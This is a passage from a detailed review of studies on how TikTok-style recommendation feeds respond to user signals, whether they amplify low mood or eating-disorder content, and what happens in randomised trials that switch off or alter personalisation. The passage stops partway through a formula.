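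The team then cloned the accounts by recording the messages in which the app reported each viewing to TikTok and sending them again on behalf of new accounts. In a check with four clones, the original and its copies received similar numbers of cooking clips, and far more than fresh accounts did. Cloning gives a cleaner comparison than pairs of new accounts because the copies share a whole viewing history and differ only in what they do next.

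In a first trial, cooking made up 30.5% of clips for clones that kept watching the topic, 16% for clones that skipped it, and 4.75% for clones that marked each cooking clip "Not Interested". The last share was statistically indistinguishable from that of accounts with no interest in cooking. These clones watched each clip before pressing the button, so the button affected the feed more than the viewing did.

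The main experiment had five runs per topic. After 200 clips of skipping or pressing the button, some clones went back to watching the topic, while others kept rejecting it. Kaplan and colleagues counted a relapse when the clones that went back got significantly more of the topic than the others.

| Topic (5 runs each) | Button beat skipping | Relapse after skipping | Relapse after the button |
|---|---|---|---|
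| Cooking | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Fitness | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Sports betting | 4 | 2 | 1 |

So skipping alone often failed to keep a topic away once the account showed interest again. The button worked better, but users have to open the "Share" menu or long-press to reach it, and many may not know about it. The relapse count for betting may be low partly because an account that sees few betting clips has few chances to watch one.

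Some TikTok users complain that the button doesn't work, and Kaplan and colleagues don't think their results refute those complaints. A person would rarely reject a topic as consistently as the scripts did for 200 clips, and a real but partial reduction could still disappoint. On the other hand, a person might find something they liked better, as the scripts did not, and that could push the unwanted topic out faster.

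### Known interests and new ones

TikTok shows people clips that fit their apparent interests, which engineers call exploitation, and mixes in clips outside those interests, which they call exploration. Someone who has finished ten baking clips might get another baking clip (exploitation) or a clip of a blacksmith at work (exploration).

In *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) estimated the balance between exploitation and exploration from viewing histories that people had donated to Zannettou and colleagues. They took the first 1,000 clips of each of 220 users and labelled a clip as exploitation if it was linked to the user's past. For example, its creator might have appeared in the previous 50 clips, or it might have shared a hashtag with a clip the user had recently liked or finished. They counted all other clips as exploration.

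By this rule, slightly more than half of the clips were exploitation. But unrelated clips can share a hashtag, so some links are accidental. When the team shuffled clips between users, about 20% still qualified. Subtracting that leaves about 30%, so they estimated that 30% to 50% of clips followed known interests.

The rule depends on hashtags and creators, so it would miss clips that the recommender chose because people with similar viewing habits had enjoyed them. The true share could be higher.

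The team also compared the 40 users with the most exploitation to the 40 with the least. The first group liked 14% of their clips, compared with 3% for the second. Followed creators supplied 30% of the first group's clips and 2% of the second's. Vombatkere and colleagues conclude that likes and follows do the most to personalise a feed. But their rule uses likes and follows to decide what counts as exploitation, so people who like and follow more would score higher even if the recommender ignored both.

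The two groups skipped clips within a second at similar rates, 11% and 9%, and Roesner told UW News (2024) that fast skipping did not seem to affect the feed as much. But in the cloned accounts, which are better evidence on this point, skipping alone roughly halved the cooking clips in their feeds.

### Likes and missing clips

In *Counting How the Seconds Count*, Masood, Kannan and colleagues (2026) compared clips by their content instead of their hashtags. They collected 100 viewing histories and used a model that processes video and sound to turn each of 2.65 million clips into a list of 100 numbers, so that similar clips have similar lists. They then sorted the clips into 100 groups, such as pets or make-up tutorials. As a check, they asked 22 volunteers to distinguish pairs of clips in the same group from random pairs, and the volunteers were right 85% of the time.

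On an average day, the donors spent about half their viewing time on just five groups, but about four of those five were different the next day. Over six months, a donor's five favourite groups took up only about 22% of viewing time. A feed that looks narrow on a single day can therefore be broad over six months. Some of the turnover must be due to chance, since one or two long clips can lift a group into a day's top five.

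Masood and colleagues examined about 83,000 likes and found that the clips shown just after a like were less similar to the liked clip than those shown just before it, although many users believe that a like immediately brings more of the same. The ten clips after a like were on average 4.6 units further from the liked clip than the ten before it, on a scale where two gaming clips were 28 units apart and a gaming clip and a concert clip were about 58 apart. Over 100 clips the difference was only 0.35 units, in the same direction. Shares gave a similar result.

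This rules out a large, immediate increase in similar clips, but liking may still have an effect. People may tend to like a clip when the feed is already showing a run of similar ones, and when the run ends, the next clips will differ whether or not the like had an effect. Researchers could test this fairly by cloning an account and pressing "like" in only one copy. The donors also watched 332 clips a day on average, so an effect that took a day to build up would not show within 100 clips.

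The average number of likes on the clips people saw also fell over the months, which the team takes as a sign that the feed was learning their niche tastes. The 2025 replication gives reason to doubt that. In its tests of likes and follows on set topics, the clips' popularity fell by 64% for the accounts that sent signals and by 66% for their controls.

Masood and colleagues also altered live feeds. Participants watched their own For You feed in a web browser for two ten-minute sessions. In one session, a browser extension secretly removed 5% or 30% of the clips at random. Afterwards, they rated how engaging each session had been on a scale from 1 to 7.

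Among 21 people who lost 5% of the clips, average ratings were nearly the same, at 4.95 for the altered feed and 4.90 for the normal one. Among 34 who lost 30%, the altered feed averaged 4.79 and the normal one 5.26. The test statistic for the larger group was zero, so nobody in it rated the altered feed higher. The gap in that group would fit about half of them rating the altered feed one point lower and the rest rating both the same.

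Random removal should take out good and bad clips alike, so the team infers that the order of the clips matters, perhaps because the recommender spaces out similar ones. Another possible explanation is that removing so many clips made the page load less smoothly. The experiment could not show whether people would have stopped watching sooner, because every session was fixed at ten minutes.

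## Whether feeds reflect or worsen users' low mood

Test accounts have no moods, so they can't show how a drifting feed affects someone who is unwell. A person with an eating disorder may stop at clips about food and weight because the illness makes them hard to skip. The recommender probably treats the pause as interest and shows more of them.

Researchers can interpret the resulting feed in two ways. It may reflect an interest the person already had, in which case they would have found about as many similar clips through searches or friends without it. Or it may amplify their exposure, showing them more of these clips than they would have chosen.

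Ranking can turn a slight preference for sad clips into heavy exposure to them. Suppose a person shown clips at random would finish 55% of the sad ones and 50% of the others. A recommender that ranked clips only by predicted completion would place every sad clip above every other clip. Real feeds mix in other material, so the effect would be milder, but it would still have started with the person's own taste.

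What counts as choosing is also unclear. People can watch a clip to the end and then wish it had never appeared. The recommender records that they watched it, but has no record of their regret unless they do something about it, such as pressing "Not Interested".

A feed that exactly reflects a user's illness could still worsen it, and a feed that shows extra sad clips could leave the user's mood unchanged, so neither pattern establishes whether the clips do harm.

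### Likes and watch time in patients' feeds

Griffiths, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Does TikTok contribute to eating disorders?*, compared the feeds of 42 people with eating disorders, 76% of whom had anorexia, with those of 49 healthy people. They analysed the 1.03 million clips that TikTok delivered to the two groups over one month, about 11,000 per person. They looked for clips about appearance, dieting and exercise, and for "toxic" clips that encourage disordered eating. In a later paper, *Blurring the Boundaries* (2026), Griffiths, Martyn and colleagues reported that people who saw more of the toxic clips tended to have more severe symptoms.

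That link is consistent with both explanations. To distinguish between them, the 2024 team modelled how likely each person's feed was to deliver a given kind of clip and, separately, how likely the person was to like it. If patients get far more dieting clips than healthy people but like them no more often, their feeds seem to be showing them more of these clips than they want.

Likes are only a partial control for predisposition, however. Of two women who never like anything, one might watch dieting clips to the end while the other swipes them away after two seconds. Adjusting only for likes would treat them as equally interested and attribute any difference between their feeds to the recommender, even though the first woman's viewing had shaped her feed.

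The tests with scripted accounts showed that what an account watches affects what the feed recommends. Likes are also rare in donated logs, so the recommender has to learn mostly from other behaviour.

Patients describe the same process in *'Falling down the rabbit hole'*, for which Parnell and colleagues interviewed 17 young adults in the United Kingdom who had experienced eating disorders. Participants said that after they watched a single clip, TikTok kept showing them more of the same and they found it hard to escape. Another of the study's themes was "Morbid Curiosity". A person can watch out of curiosity or dread without wanting more, and someone hiding an illness may be especially reluctant to like a video.

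Researchers could control for watch time, which they can estimate from TikTok's data file. But six months of a feed full of dieting clips may have made a person more absorbed in them. In that case, adjusting for current watch time would remove part of the effect the researchers want to measure. How people behave in the first days of a new account, before the feed has adapted, would be a better guide to predisposition, but one month of clips from people who have already trained their feeds doesn't include those days.

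Clips about recovery tend to arrive together with clips that encourage the illness, which is a further problem for people trying to recover. The 2026 paper appears to use the same 42 patients, all with a clinical diagnosis. Its team sorted the clips by hashtag and found that patients who received more recovery clips also received more of the harmful kind. The rank correlation was 0.91, where 1 would mean that both counts ranked the patients in exactly the same order. This is partly because patients who watch more receive more clips of every kind, but the correlation was still 0.81 with total viewing held constant.

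The team also examined 250 popular posts with recovery hashtags and found that half contained elements that encourage disordered eating, so recovery content and harmful content overlap within single posts as well as between them.

Griffiths and colleagues suspect that the recommender connects the two subjects because both hold the same viewers' attention, which they call algorithmic linkage. For a patient who wanted only recovery clips, this would be amplification. But a patient who watches both kinds would produce the same correlation without any such link. Creators also sometimes put both kinds of hashtag on one clip. About a quarter of the clips the team identified had both, and the team left these out of the main analysis. A test account that watched only recovery clips would distinguish between the two explanations. The paper cites a similar study by Golbeck, in which Pinterest recommended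 posts that reinforce eating disorders after users viewed posts about recovery.

Removing all eating-disorder content from patients' feeds would also remove material that helps some of them. In Loughborough University's *New research shows social media algorithms can both harm and help people with eating disorders*, Paula Saukko, who led an interview study, says that many participants used the platforms to find practical recovery advice and body-positive messages, although supportive spaces sometimes triggered harmful comparisons.

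### Clips that people did not search for

The best figures on how young people come across self-harm content are from a survey of English pupils in the first half of 2025. In *Algorithmically driven exposure to online self-harm content*, Bear, Soneson and colleagues (2026) analysed answers from students aged 11 to 18 at 49 schools and colleges, mostly in Liverpool and Oxfordshire. Of the 28,797 who answered the relevant question, 34.5% had come across self-harm content in the past month, including 42% of girls and 24% of boys. More than half of those who had seen it had done so only once or twice.

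The team then asked how the content had reached them, and students could tick several answers.

| Route | Share of exposed students |
|---|---|
| Appeared in the feed or as a suggestion | 66.2% |
| Embedded in unrelated content | 23.5% |
| Accidental, such as a misleading link | 12.1% |
| Shared by someone | 8.1% |
| Searched for it | 7.5% |
| Other | 15.1% |

Altogether, 72.9% ticked only routes that involved neither searching for the material nor being sent it by someone else. This is strong evidence that most of these students did not set out to find it. It is weaker evidence of amplification, because students know whether they typed a search but not why a clip turned up in their feed. Someone who lingered on videos about feeling low would still truthfully answer that they had not searched. The question also covered all online platforms. Bear and colleagues did not ask what the content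 was like, so a clip about getting help could count as exposure.

Students who had seen such content had more symptoms of depression, however they had come across it. With the other measured factors held constant, a depression score one standard deviation higher was associated with 1.53 times the odds of having only unsought exposure. If 27 in 100 students with an average score had been exposed in this way, about 36 in 100 would have been at the higher score. The corresponding odds ratio for students who had only searched was 2.30.

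The higher figure for searchers fits the view that feeds reflect low mood, since students with more symptoms were more likely to look for such content. In the 2023 round of the survey, about two-thirds of the students who had looked for it gave reasons that could be positive, such as finding support.

Bear and colleagues suggest that searching may train the feed and so lead to more unsought encounters. They point out that 59% of students with only unsought exposure had seen the content just once or twice, compared with about 30% in each of the search-only and mixed-route groups. But students in the search-only group had not ticked the feed as a route, so their frequent encounters can't show that the feed responded to their searches. The mixed group is also a poor test, because a student who has seen the content only once can hardly have come across it in several ways.

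Other surveys also don't show what the same people would have seen in a different feed. In the preprint *TikTok, Body Image Content, and User Wellbeing*, 51.7% of users said they had been shown clips about body image, diet or fitness without searching for them. *Is the Online Safety Act reducing teens' exposure to harmful content?* (2026), a briefing from the British campaign group Molly Rose Foundation, reports that 34% of 13- to 17-year-olds had seen high-risk content about suicide, self-harm, depression or eating disorders in the previous week, a share that had barely changed in the year since the Act took effect.

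Amnesty International tested TikTok's For You feed with its own accounts, which removed the user's predisposition as a factor. Lisa Dittmer (2026) describes this research in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?*. A study Amnesty published in 2023 found that the feed could draw children who engaged with clips about mental health towards depressive and suicidal content. In its 2025 study, a child's account went from a few sad clips to a stream of depressive ones, some about suicidal thoughts, in less than an hour. TikTok has repeatedly disputed such findings, pointing to its content rules and user controls. It also called the European Commission's similar preliminary finding on "rabbit holes" fundamentally inaccurate.

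No depressed child was using these accounts, so illness can't explain the videos they received. The tests show that TikTok's safeguards did not stop it from recommending dangerous content to accounts that showed an interest in sad clips. They are less informative about amplification, because repeatedly engaging with sad clips is effectively a request for more. Whether a real child would get the same videos depends on how often they would swipe past the sad ones. Quick adaptation isn't specific to sad content either, since the feeds of Baumann and colleagues' gaming accounts also adapted quickly.

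*How to Hack Media Choices to Improve Mental Health* (Russell, 2026) reports on research at the University of California, Davis, in which college students with depression or anxiety tended to choose media that might improve their mood. If the same holds for short videos, a gloomy feed does not simply give depressed people what they would choose themselves. But lonely students tended to choose media likely to make them feel worse, and many depressed people are also lonely. The finding is also about media choices in general, so it is a reason to doubt that feeds merely reflect users' low mood, but it does not rule that out.

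### Symptoms and brain responses

In *Neural emotional processing of personally recommended short-video content and depressive symptoms* (Computers in Human Behavior, 2026), Leung and colleagues compared the content of people's own feeds with their depressive symptoms. They recruited 60 young adults, mostly women, from undergraduate psychology courses. Each participant watched one set of clips from their own TikTok or Instagram account and another from new accounts with no viewing history, according to epocrates' *Content, not screen time, tied to depression* (2026).

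About a fifth of the recommended clips were about friendships or romantic partners, and the team rated these as positive, neutral or negative. Participants with more depressive symptoms had fewer positive clips of this kind in their feeds, and more negative and neutral ones. The result held after the team accounted for sex and total screen time.

While participants watched, electrodes on the scalp recorded frontal alpha asymmetry, the balance of activity between the left and right front of the brain. Alpha waves are a slow rhythm that weakens where the brain is more active. Researchers usually calculate the balance as

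$$\text{asymmetry} = \ln(\alpha_{\text{right}}) - \ln(\alpha_{\text{left}})$$

where each α is the strength of the rhythm on that side. A lower value means relatively more activity on the right, which researchers associate with negative emotion. Participants with more symptoms showed this rightward tilt during their own clips but not during the clips from new accounts.

The comparison with new accounts makes it less likely that depressed people respond negatively to every video, because the tilt should then have appeared with both sets. Something about their own feeds mattered. The feeds may have been sending them clips that made them feel worse, or the recommender may have found clips close to troubles they already had. A student going through a break-up might be depressed, watch clips about break-ups and react strongly to them without the feed having worsened their mood.

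Personalisation didn't seem to make viewing worse for the group overall. Brain responses to the two sets of clips were similar on average, and participants said they liked their own recommendations more, epocrates reports. Enjoyment is weak evidence that the recommendations are harmless, though, since people can enjoy clips that do them no good. The study measured symptoms only once, in a small group, and a brain response during a clip can't show how a person feels a week later.

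To find out whether clips can cause harm, researchers have to control who sees what. Blackburn and Hogg did this in *#ForYou?*, an experiment on TikTok clips and women's body image. Scimex's *Less than 10 mins of TikTok may be enough to make women feel worse about their bodies* (2024) reports that women felt worse about their bodies after less than ten minutes, even when the clips were neutral, and that diet clips had the worst effect. The larger effect of diet clips is evidence that content matters. The drop in body satisfaction after neutral clips might come from watching TikTok at all, or from having to think about one's appearance for a questionnaire. No recommender picked the clips, so the experiment suggests that more exposure would hurt, but it doesn't test whether feeds increase exposure, which the amplification story also requires.

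Over longer periods, the influence may run both ways. Researchers who surveyed more than 11,000 American adolescents over five years found signs of a cycle in mid-adolescence, especially among girls, in which compulsive use of social media tended to come before a rise in depressive symptoms, and depressive symptoms before a rise in such use (Dolan, 2026, *Scientists expected social media to link to teen depression and anxiety alike*). The study found no such cycle for anxiety. Because the researchers measured habits rather than which clips the adolescents watched, the cycle could come from sad content, or from lost sleep and neglected friends under any kind of feed.

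The effects of clips meant to help are also hard to assess. Griffiths and colleagues (2026) found no evidence that patients who received more recovery clips had milder or more severe symptoms. But a study of only 42 patients would miss a correlation weaker than about 0.3 more than half the time, so a small to moderate benefit or harm could have gone undetected.

### Data that would separate the readings

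Logs that follow a person's feed and behaviour from the day the account is opened would help most with the question of exposure. If the feed reflects the person's mood, the share of sad clips should rise after they start watching such clips for longer, whereas a feed that amplifies low mood could show more of them even while the person's response stays the same or cools. For example, a rise in sad clips from 5% of the feed in January to 20% in March would suggest amplification if the proportion the person finished fell from 60% to 40% over the same period.

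Researchers would also need to measure people's symptoms before and after their feeds turn sad. If a person's mood fell first, that would suggest the feed was reflecting it. If the feed turned sad first, the clips might have contributed to the low mood, although something else, such as a break-up, could have caused both changes.

Researchers could test whether feeds reflect or worsen low mood by randomly assigning some users a feed ranked without their history and keeping it running for weeks. If sad clips became rare and people did not search for them, personalisation must have been supplying more than they would seek out. If people searched for the clips and soon saw as many as before, the feed had mostly been showing them what they would have looked for anyway. A symptom questionnaire at the start and end would show whether the change in exposure affected how they felt.

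| Study | Clips followed over time | Symptoms before and after | Feed without the user's history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Griffiths and colleagues, 2024 | For one month | No | No |
| Leung and colleagues | No | No | Yes, for one set of clips |
| Bear and colleagues | No, students recalled a month | No | No |
| US cohort reported by Dolan | No | Yes, over five years | No |

Amnesty's accounts could be followed from their first clip, but they had no symptoms to measure.

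Most studies of eating disorders on TikTok analyse the content of sampled videos, according to the review *TikTok and Eating Disorders*. Evidence is scarce partly because these studies show which videos are on the platform, but not who sees them or what happens to those viewers afterwards.

Two projects may provide some of the missing data. University of Melbourne's *TikTok use among people with and without eating disorders* describes a project, led by Griffiths and Harris, that will examine how variables change over time. Leung's team is collecting data from 13- to 16-year-olds for a possible long-term study of recommendations and mood. A randomised trial with patients would be harder to arrange, but it would not require sending them harmful clips, because half could keep their usual feed while the other half had personalisation switched off.

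## Experiments that change or switch off personalised ranking

Random assignment gives two groups about the same mix of people at the start. If one group then gets a feed that ignores their behaviour, the feedback loop between viewer and feed stops. Someone who lingers on sad clips gets no more of them than someone who swipes them away. The other group keeps its personalised feed, so comparing the two groups isolates the effect of personalisation.

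Random assignment doesn't remove the habits participants formed on a personalised feed, so these experiments measure the effect of losing personalisation. People who had never used a personalised feed might respond differently to the same non-personalised one.

Companies constantly test ranking changes but publish few of the results. Kalra found a platform willing to change the ranking on its own servers. Researchers without that access have asked volunteers to switch off personalisation themselves.

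### A feed for the average user

Kalra worked with an Indian app with about 200 million monthly users, given the pseudonym TipTop in the paper. It looks much like TikTok and grew quickly after India banned TikTok in 2020. But it carries text and images as well as videos, and many of its users come for religious posts and "good morning" greetings to forward on WhatsApp.

On 10 February 2023 the app gave about 2 million randomly chosen users a new feed. It kept another 6 million on the normal feed and out of all its other tests. The experiment ran until the end of the year. Users had agreed to such tests in the terms of service but did not know they were in one, so the results don't depend on who volunteers or on people trying to please researchers.

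TipTop's recommender describes each user and each post with a list of numbers and scores a post by how well the two lists match. For people on the new feed, the app replaced the user's list with a random one close to the control group's average. The recommender therefore still ranked posts, but for a hypothetical person with roughly average tastes, although the paper describes the new feed as random.

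Suppose, for example, that each list has two numbers, one for devotional posts and one for cricket, and the score is the sum of the products.

| Post | Score for a cricket fan (0.1, 0.9) | Score for the average user (0.5, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Devotional image (0.9, 0.1) | 0.18 | 0.49 |
| Cricket clip (0.1, 0.9) | 0.82 | 0.41 |

When the cricket fan is switched from the normal feed to the new one, the devotional image replaces the cricket clip at the top. A user whose tastes were already close to the average would hardly notice the change.

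The experiment compares a feed tailored to each user with one tailored to a typical user. Randomly chosen posts from the 2 million uploaded in Hindi each day would probably have driven users away faster.

### Less time, fewer posts, fewer visits

Kalra analysed 231,814 Hindi-language users who had viewed at least 200 posts in December 2022. Of these, 63,041 had the new feed. The table gives averages for the first month.

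| Per user | Normal feed | New feed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in the app | about 7 hours | about 4.5 hours | −35% |
| Posts viewed | 247 | 212 | −14% |
| Toxic posts viewed | 19 | 14 | −27% |

"Toxic" here means rude or abusive according to a Google text classifier. Kalra's main concern was hatred of India's Muslim minority. People on the new feed also logged in less often and were more likely to leave the app altogether.

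Time spent can fall further than the number of posts viewed because it also depends on the average time spent on each post. If time falls to 65% of its old level and posts viewed to 86%, time per post must fall to about 76% (0.65 ÷ 0.86). A post that doesn't suit the viewer counts as viewed even if they swipe past it in a second. The mix of posts could matter too. A greeting takes a few seconds to read and a video can take a minute, so a feed with more greetings and fewer videos would take less time even if people liked it just as much.

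The drop of a quarter in time per post is only a rough figure, because Kalra's post counts are hard to reconcile. In December the average user in the sample spent close to 7 hours in the app and viewed 1,087 posts, or about 23 seconds per post. In the first month of the experiment, people with the normal feed again spent close to 7 hours but viewed only 247 posts, or about 100 seconds per post. Habits are unlikely to change that much in two months, so the two counts probably cover different sets of posts. The comparison between the groups is still fair, since the same counting rules applied to both.

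Kalra also sorted users into fifths by how much of their December feed had been toxic. Logins fell by a similar amount in every fifth, but time fell most in the top fifth, so for people with unusual tastes the poorer fit mostly shortened their visits. The top fifth also viewed 23% fewer posts. The bottom fifth did not view fewer posts, although their feeds had changed more than those of people in the middle, so a mismatch with people's tastes doesn't always make them view less.

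Some of the lost time went to other apps. In a survey of more than 8,000 users, those who had seen the most toxic posts before the experiment reported spending more time on other platforms if they had the new feed, so their total screen time must have fallen by less than their time on TipTop. Users would probably also move to other apps if a regulator changed the ranking on only one. Changing the ranking for all users might also lead creators to make different posts, which a test on 1% of users could not reveal.

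The size of the effect may not carry over to TikTok. Seven hours a month is about 14 minutes a day, far below the 50 to 90 minutes typical of people who donated their TikTok logs. Without personalisation, heavier users' time on the app might fall more because they have more time to cut, or less because opening the app has become automatic. The direction of the effect is much more likely to carry over, and this is the best available evidence that personalisation itself lengthens use and brings people back.

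### Did people's tastes change?

The experiment also provides evidence on whether feeds supply more of something than people would look for themselves. Among users who had previously seen the most toxic posts, those on the normal feed saw 38 in a month and those on the new feed saw 49% fewer. Users on the new feed could have made up the difference by searching, and they did search more, but searches accounted for only 0.01% of the posts that users viewed. Most people who had been getting a lot of toxic posts did not seek them out.

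Users on the new feed hadn't lost their taste for toxic posts, though. They saw 27% fewer but shared only 20% fewer, and their chance of sharing a toxic post they had seen rose by 18%. Political attitudes were the same in both groups after the experiment, and the survey was large enough to rule out a difference of 5 percentage points. In Kalra's model, a 1% cut in toxic posts reduces toxic sharing by 0.16%. The model assumes that people's tastes are fixed, so this estimate can't count as independent proof that they are.

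The recommender had a large effect on how many hateful posts people saw, but a small effect on how much they wanted to share them. Sad clips might work differently because they could change a person's mood, and mood can change faster than political views. Kalra's survey covered time use and political attitudes, not mood.

### Volunteers who switch it off

Smaller trials have measured how people feel. European users have been able to turn off TikTok's personalisation since the company adapted to the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms. Tubefilter (2023) reported that the option would replace personalised recommendations with more generally popular videos, which makes the non-personalised feed broadly similar to Kalra's.

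*For you vs. for everyone* (2025) followed 88 TikTok users who kept their normal feed for a week and then spent a week on a less personalised one. In the second week they opened the app less often and spent less time on it, according to screenshots from their phones. They also felt more in control of their use and enjoyed it less. But everyone had the normal week first and there was no comparison group, so some or all of the drop in use might have come from filling in a questionnaire about TikTok every day for two weeks.

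Masciantonio and Gugushvili's *What Tiktok Personalization Reveals About Human-Ai Interaction* (2025) reports a two-week field experiment with 612 people in the EU, some of whom turned personalisation off while a comparison group kept it on. Problematic use fell among those who turned it off, and their mental health showed no measurable change. An earlier SIPS conference abstract, *Lessons Learned from a Field Experiment on TikTok's Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), gives 700 participants, so some may have dropped out. If people who hated the plain feed were the most likely to quit, the results would make it look better than it was. Participants also knew which feed they had, and turning off the algorithm may in itself make people feel more in control.

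The most ambitious trial of this kind took place on Douyin. Gao, Gao and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Personalization and Digital Addiction*, set out the plan. Participants fell at random into one of three groups for four weeks:

- The control group used Douyin as they liked.
- The no-personalisation group logged out of their accounts and could use Douyin only as guests.
- The no-use group stayed off Douyin.

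Every Sunday, participants sent in a screenshot of their phone's screen-time report. They also followed the researchers' Douyin account, which let a program check eight times a day whether they were logged in. People in the two restricted groups earned an extra 10 yuan for each week they followed the rules. To measure wellbeing, the researchers asked participants to rate from 1 to 10 how lonely, happy, stressed and anxious they had felt, how well they could concentrate and how well they had slept, then added up the answers. Participants also solved puzzles that tested reasoning and attention.

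The team registered a first round, with students and members of the public, for May to July 2022 (Gao, 2022, *A Field Experiment on Douyin Usage*), and another from December 2024, with a target of 250 people per group (Gao, 2025, *A Field Experiment on Douyin (TikTok)*). The results are in an abstract, *Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction*, which does not name the round or give effect sizes. After the four weeks, the no-personalisation group used Douyin less than the control group, rated their work or study as more efficient and thought worse of the app. The no-use group went back to using Douyin about as much as the control group and reported lower mental health. Neither group changed in cognitive ability.

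A later abstract of the same paper reports that both groups used Douyin less during the four weeks, and that the no-personalisation group gained on an index of "cognitive competence". This gain does not necessarily contradict the earlier result, because the planned index combines puzzle scores with people's own ratings of their efficiency.

Habit is a better explanation than outdated recommendations for why four weeks of a dull Douyin had a longer effect than four weeks without it. Someone who keeps opening Douyin as a guest and being bored may stop expecting much from it, whereas someone who stays away never has that experience. Outdated recommendations could make the feed worse when users log back in, but accounts in both groups sat idle for four weeks, and the no-use group returned to normal. The evidence that the effects differed would be stronger if the team had compared the two groups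 directly, because an effect can be statistically significant in one group and not the other even when it is nearly the same size in both.

Logging out also cuts guests off from the accounts they follow and from friends on the app, so some of the fall in use could come from losing those connections rather than from worse recommendations.

The decline in the no-use group's mental health is hard to reconcile with the view that short videos are simply bad for people. Participants may have lost something that cheered them up or helped them unwind, or they may have minded being kept off an app their friends were using. A month may also have been too short for them to find other things to do. Trials of time limits and of quitting other platforms help to show how unusual the result is.

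### Too small to find a likely effect

None of these trials found that switching off personalisation improved mental health, but they could easily have missed a real improvement. With 250 people in each group, a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.25 standard deviations. With 612 people in two equal groups, the detectable difference is about 0.23. Measuring the same people before and after would make both trials somewhat more sensitive.

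The true effect is probably smaller than that. In an American experiment, four weeks without Facebook raised wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations. If losing personalisation on one app had the same effect, a simple comparison would need about 1,900 people per group to detect it reliably, far fewer than Kalra had.

Another trial could help explain how switching off personalisation works. In *The impact of algorithm and digital addiction on human capital accumulation*, Gong and colleagues (2025) planned to randomly assign about 900 undergraduates to four groups in November and December 2025, in the weeks before their exams. One group would have recommendations turned off, one a compulsory time limit, one both and one neither. The outcomes include mental health, sleep, attendance and grades. The registry entry predates the trial and has no results.

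The group with both changes helps show whether turning off recommendations improves sleep only by cutting viewing time. Suppose students slept 6.5 hours a night with neither change, 6.9 with only the time limit, and 6.8 with only recommendations turned off. If students with both changes also slept 6.9 hours, turning off recommendations would have added nothing once their time was capped, and it probably helped students without a limit by cutting their viewing. If they slept 7.2 hours, the choice of clips would matter for some other reason as well.

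The team also wanted to know whether monitoring people changes their behaviour. Students with Android phones would send in a screen-time report every week, and those with iPhones only once, at the end. This comparison is weaker than the study's others because the phones were not randomly assigned, and iPhone owners may differ from Android owners in income and habits.

Even if a trial found that using the plain feed more was good for people, it would not show whether they would choose it. In the Dutch and Douyin studies, people enjoyed the plain feed less or thought worse of the app afterwards. Gao, Lyu and Meng (2025) registered a trial, *How Different Information Nudges Influence Users to Disable Douyin’s Personalized Recommendation Algorithm*, that gives Douyin users information about the possible benefits of switching off personalisation and records whether they do so.

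A feed with less unpleasant material does not necessarily make people feel better either. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, gave desktop users of Facebook, X and Reddit a browser extension that hid hostile posts for some of them. After six weeks, symptoms of anxiety and depression among the 664 participants were 0.15 standard deviations higher with the filter than without it, and loneliness was also higher. Hiding random posts had no such effect. The harm was greater for people who got more of their posts from peers than from big accounts, and close to zero for heavy Reddit users. People have fewer personal ties to lose in a feed full of strangers' clips, so the result may not apply to TikTok. It is still a good reason not to assume that Kalra's users felt better because they saw fewer toxic posts.

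### Sleep, and similar against varied clips

Some experiments keep a recommender but change what it favours. *Effect of impact mechanism and intervention measures on sleep quality* (Feng, Ni and colleagues, 2026) studied 60 Chinese students who slept badly, watched short videos for more than two hours a day and scored high on a short-video addiction questionnaire. The researchers lent each student a phone to use between 9 and 10 in the evening for two weeks. Half got an app with a personalised feed, and the others got one that relied more on shared interests and social connections.

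Afterwards the personalised group scored 10.4 on the Pittsburgh Sleep Quality Index, which runs from 0 to 21 with higher scores for worse sleep, and the other group scored 8.7. This is a large difference, at 0.77 standard deviations. The personalised group also slept 36 minutes less. Everyone was meant to watch for the same hour, so longer viewing in that hour can't explain the difference in scores, though students may have watched more on their own phones later.

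The study is hard to interpret because the paper describes the feeds inconsistently. It defines the community feed by its "same-interest circles" and "interest connections", but then states that half of the personalised group's clips came from each of those. It describes separate groups for entertainment, knowledge and news clips, but also a roughly equal mix of all three for everybody. The community feed also took users' interests into account, so the trial did not compare personalised feeds with non-personalised ones. The result is mainly a reason to run a clearer trial.

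In the last five weeks, all 60 students received therapy exercises, an app that restricted night-time use, and group rewards for sleeping well. Sleep scores improved by 3.6 points in the personalised group and 2.8 in the other. The team had picked students who slept badly and had no untreated group, so some of the improvement could be natural recovery.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *WATCHLENS*, more cleanly isolated one feature of a recommender, the similarity of its suggestions to the current clip. They built a video platform and asked 30 students to use it for at least 20 minutes a day for four days. Students chose a clip from a varied home feed, and the platform suggested more clips beside it. For two days the suggestions came from the same category as the clip on the screen, and for the other two they came evenly from five categories. Half of the students had the similar suggestions first.

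| Median or average per student | Similar clips | Varied clips |
|---|---|---|
| Time on one clip | 44.8 s | 34.0 s |
| Clips per session | 25 | 23 |
| Watch time per session | 1,078.5 s | 700.2 s |
| Went on to a suggested clip | 72.9% | 66.3% |
| Went back to the home feed | 24.6% | 30.7% |
| Left the platform | 2.5% | 3.0% |

Students watched for about 54% longer per session with similar suggestions, mostly because they stayed longer on each clip. They were about equally likely to leave the platform after any one clip with or without them.

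The 20-minute rule may have inflated the difference in session length. A session of 1,078.5 seconds lasts 18 minutes, nearly the whole daily quota, while one of 700.2 seconds lasts under 12. A student who got bored after 12 minutes would have had to come back later for the other eight, so shorter sessions need not mean less viewing in a day. Kim and Lee also replaced the automatic swipe with a click, so viewers had chosen the clip that the similar suggestions resembled, which TikTok viewers often haven't. The finding supports the idea that similar clips keep people watching for longer once they have shown an interest, but a four-day study of 30 students can't show whether they would tire of such clips in a month.

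### When the recommender learns from the experiment

Switching personalisation off stops the recommender from learning. Most other changes to an app leave the recommender running, and it may adapt to them in ways the experimenter did not intend.

Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a campaign on one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has more than 400 million daily users. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short clips in which they kindly told viewers that it was late and time to sleep. For a week in the spring of 2022, the platform raised the score of these clips for a random 10% of its users between 1 and 5 a.m.:

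$$\text{score} = f(\text{user}, \text{video}, \text{context}) + b$$

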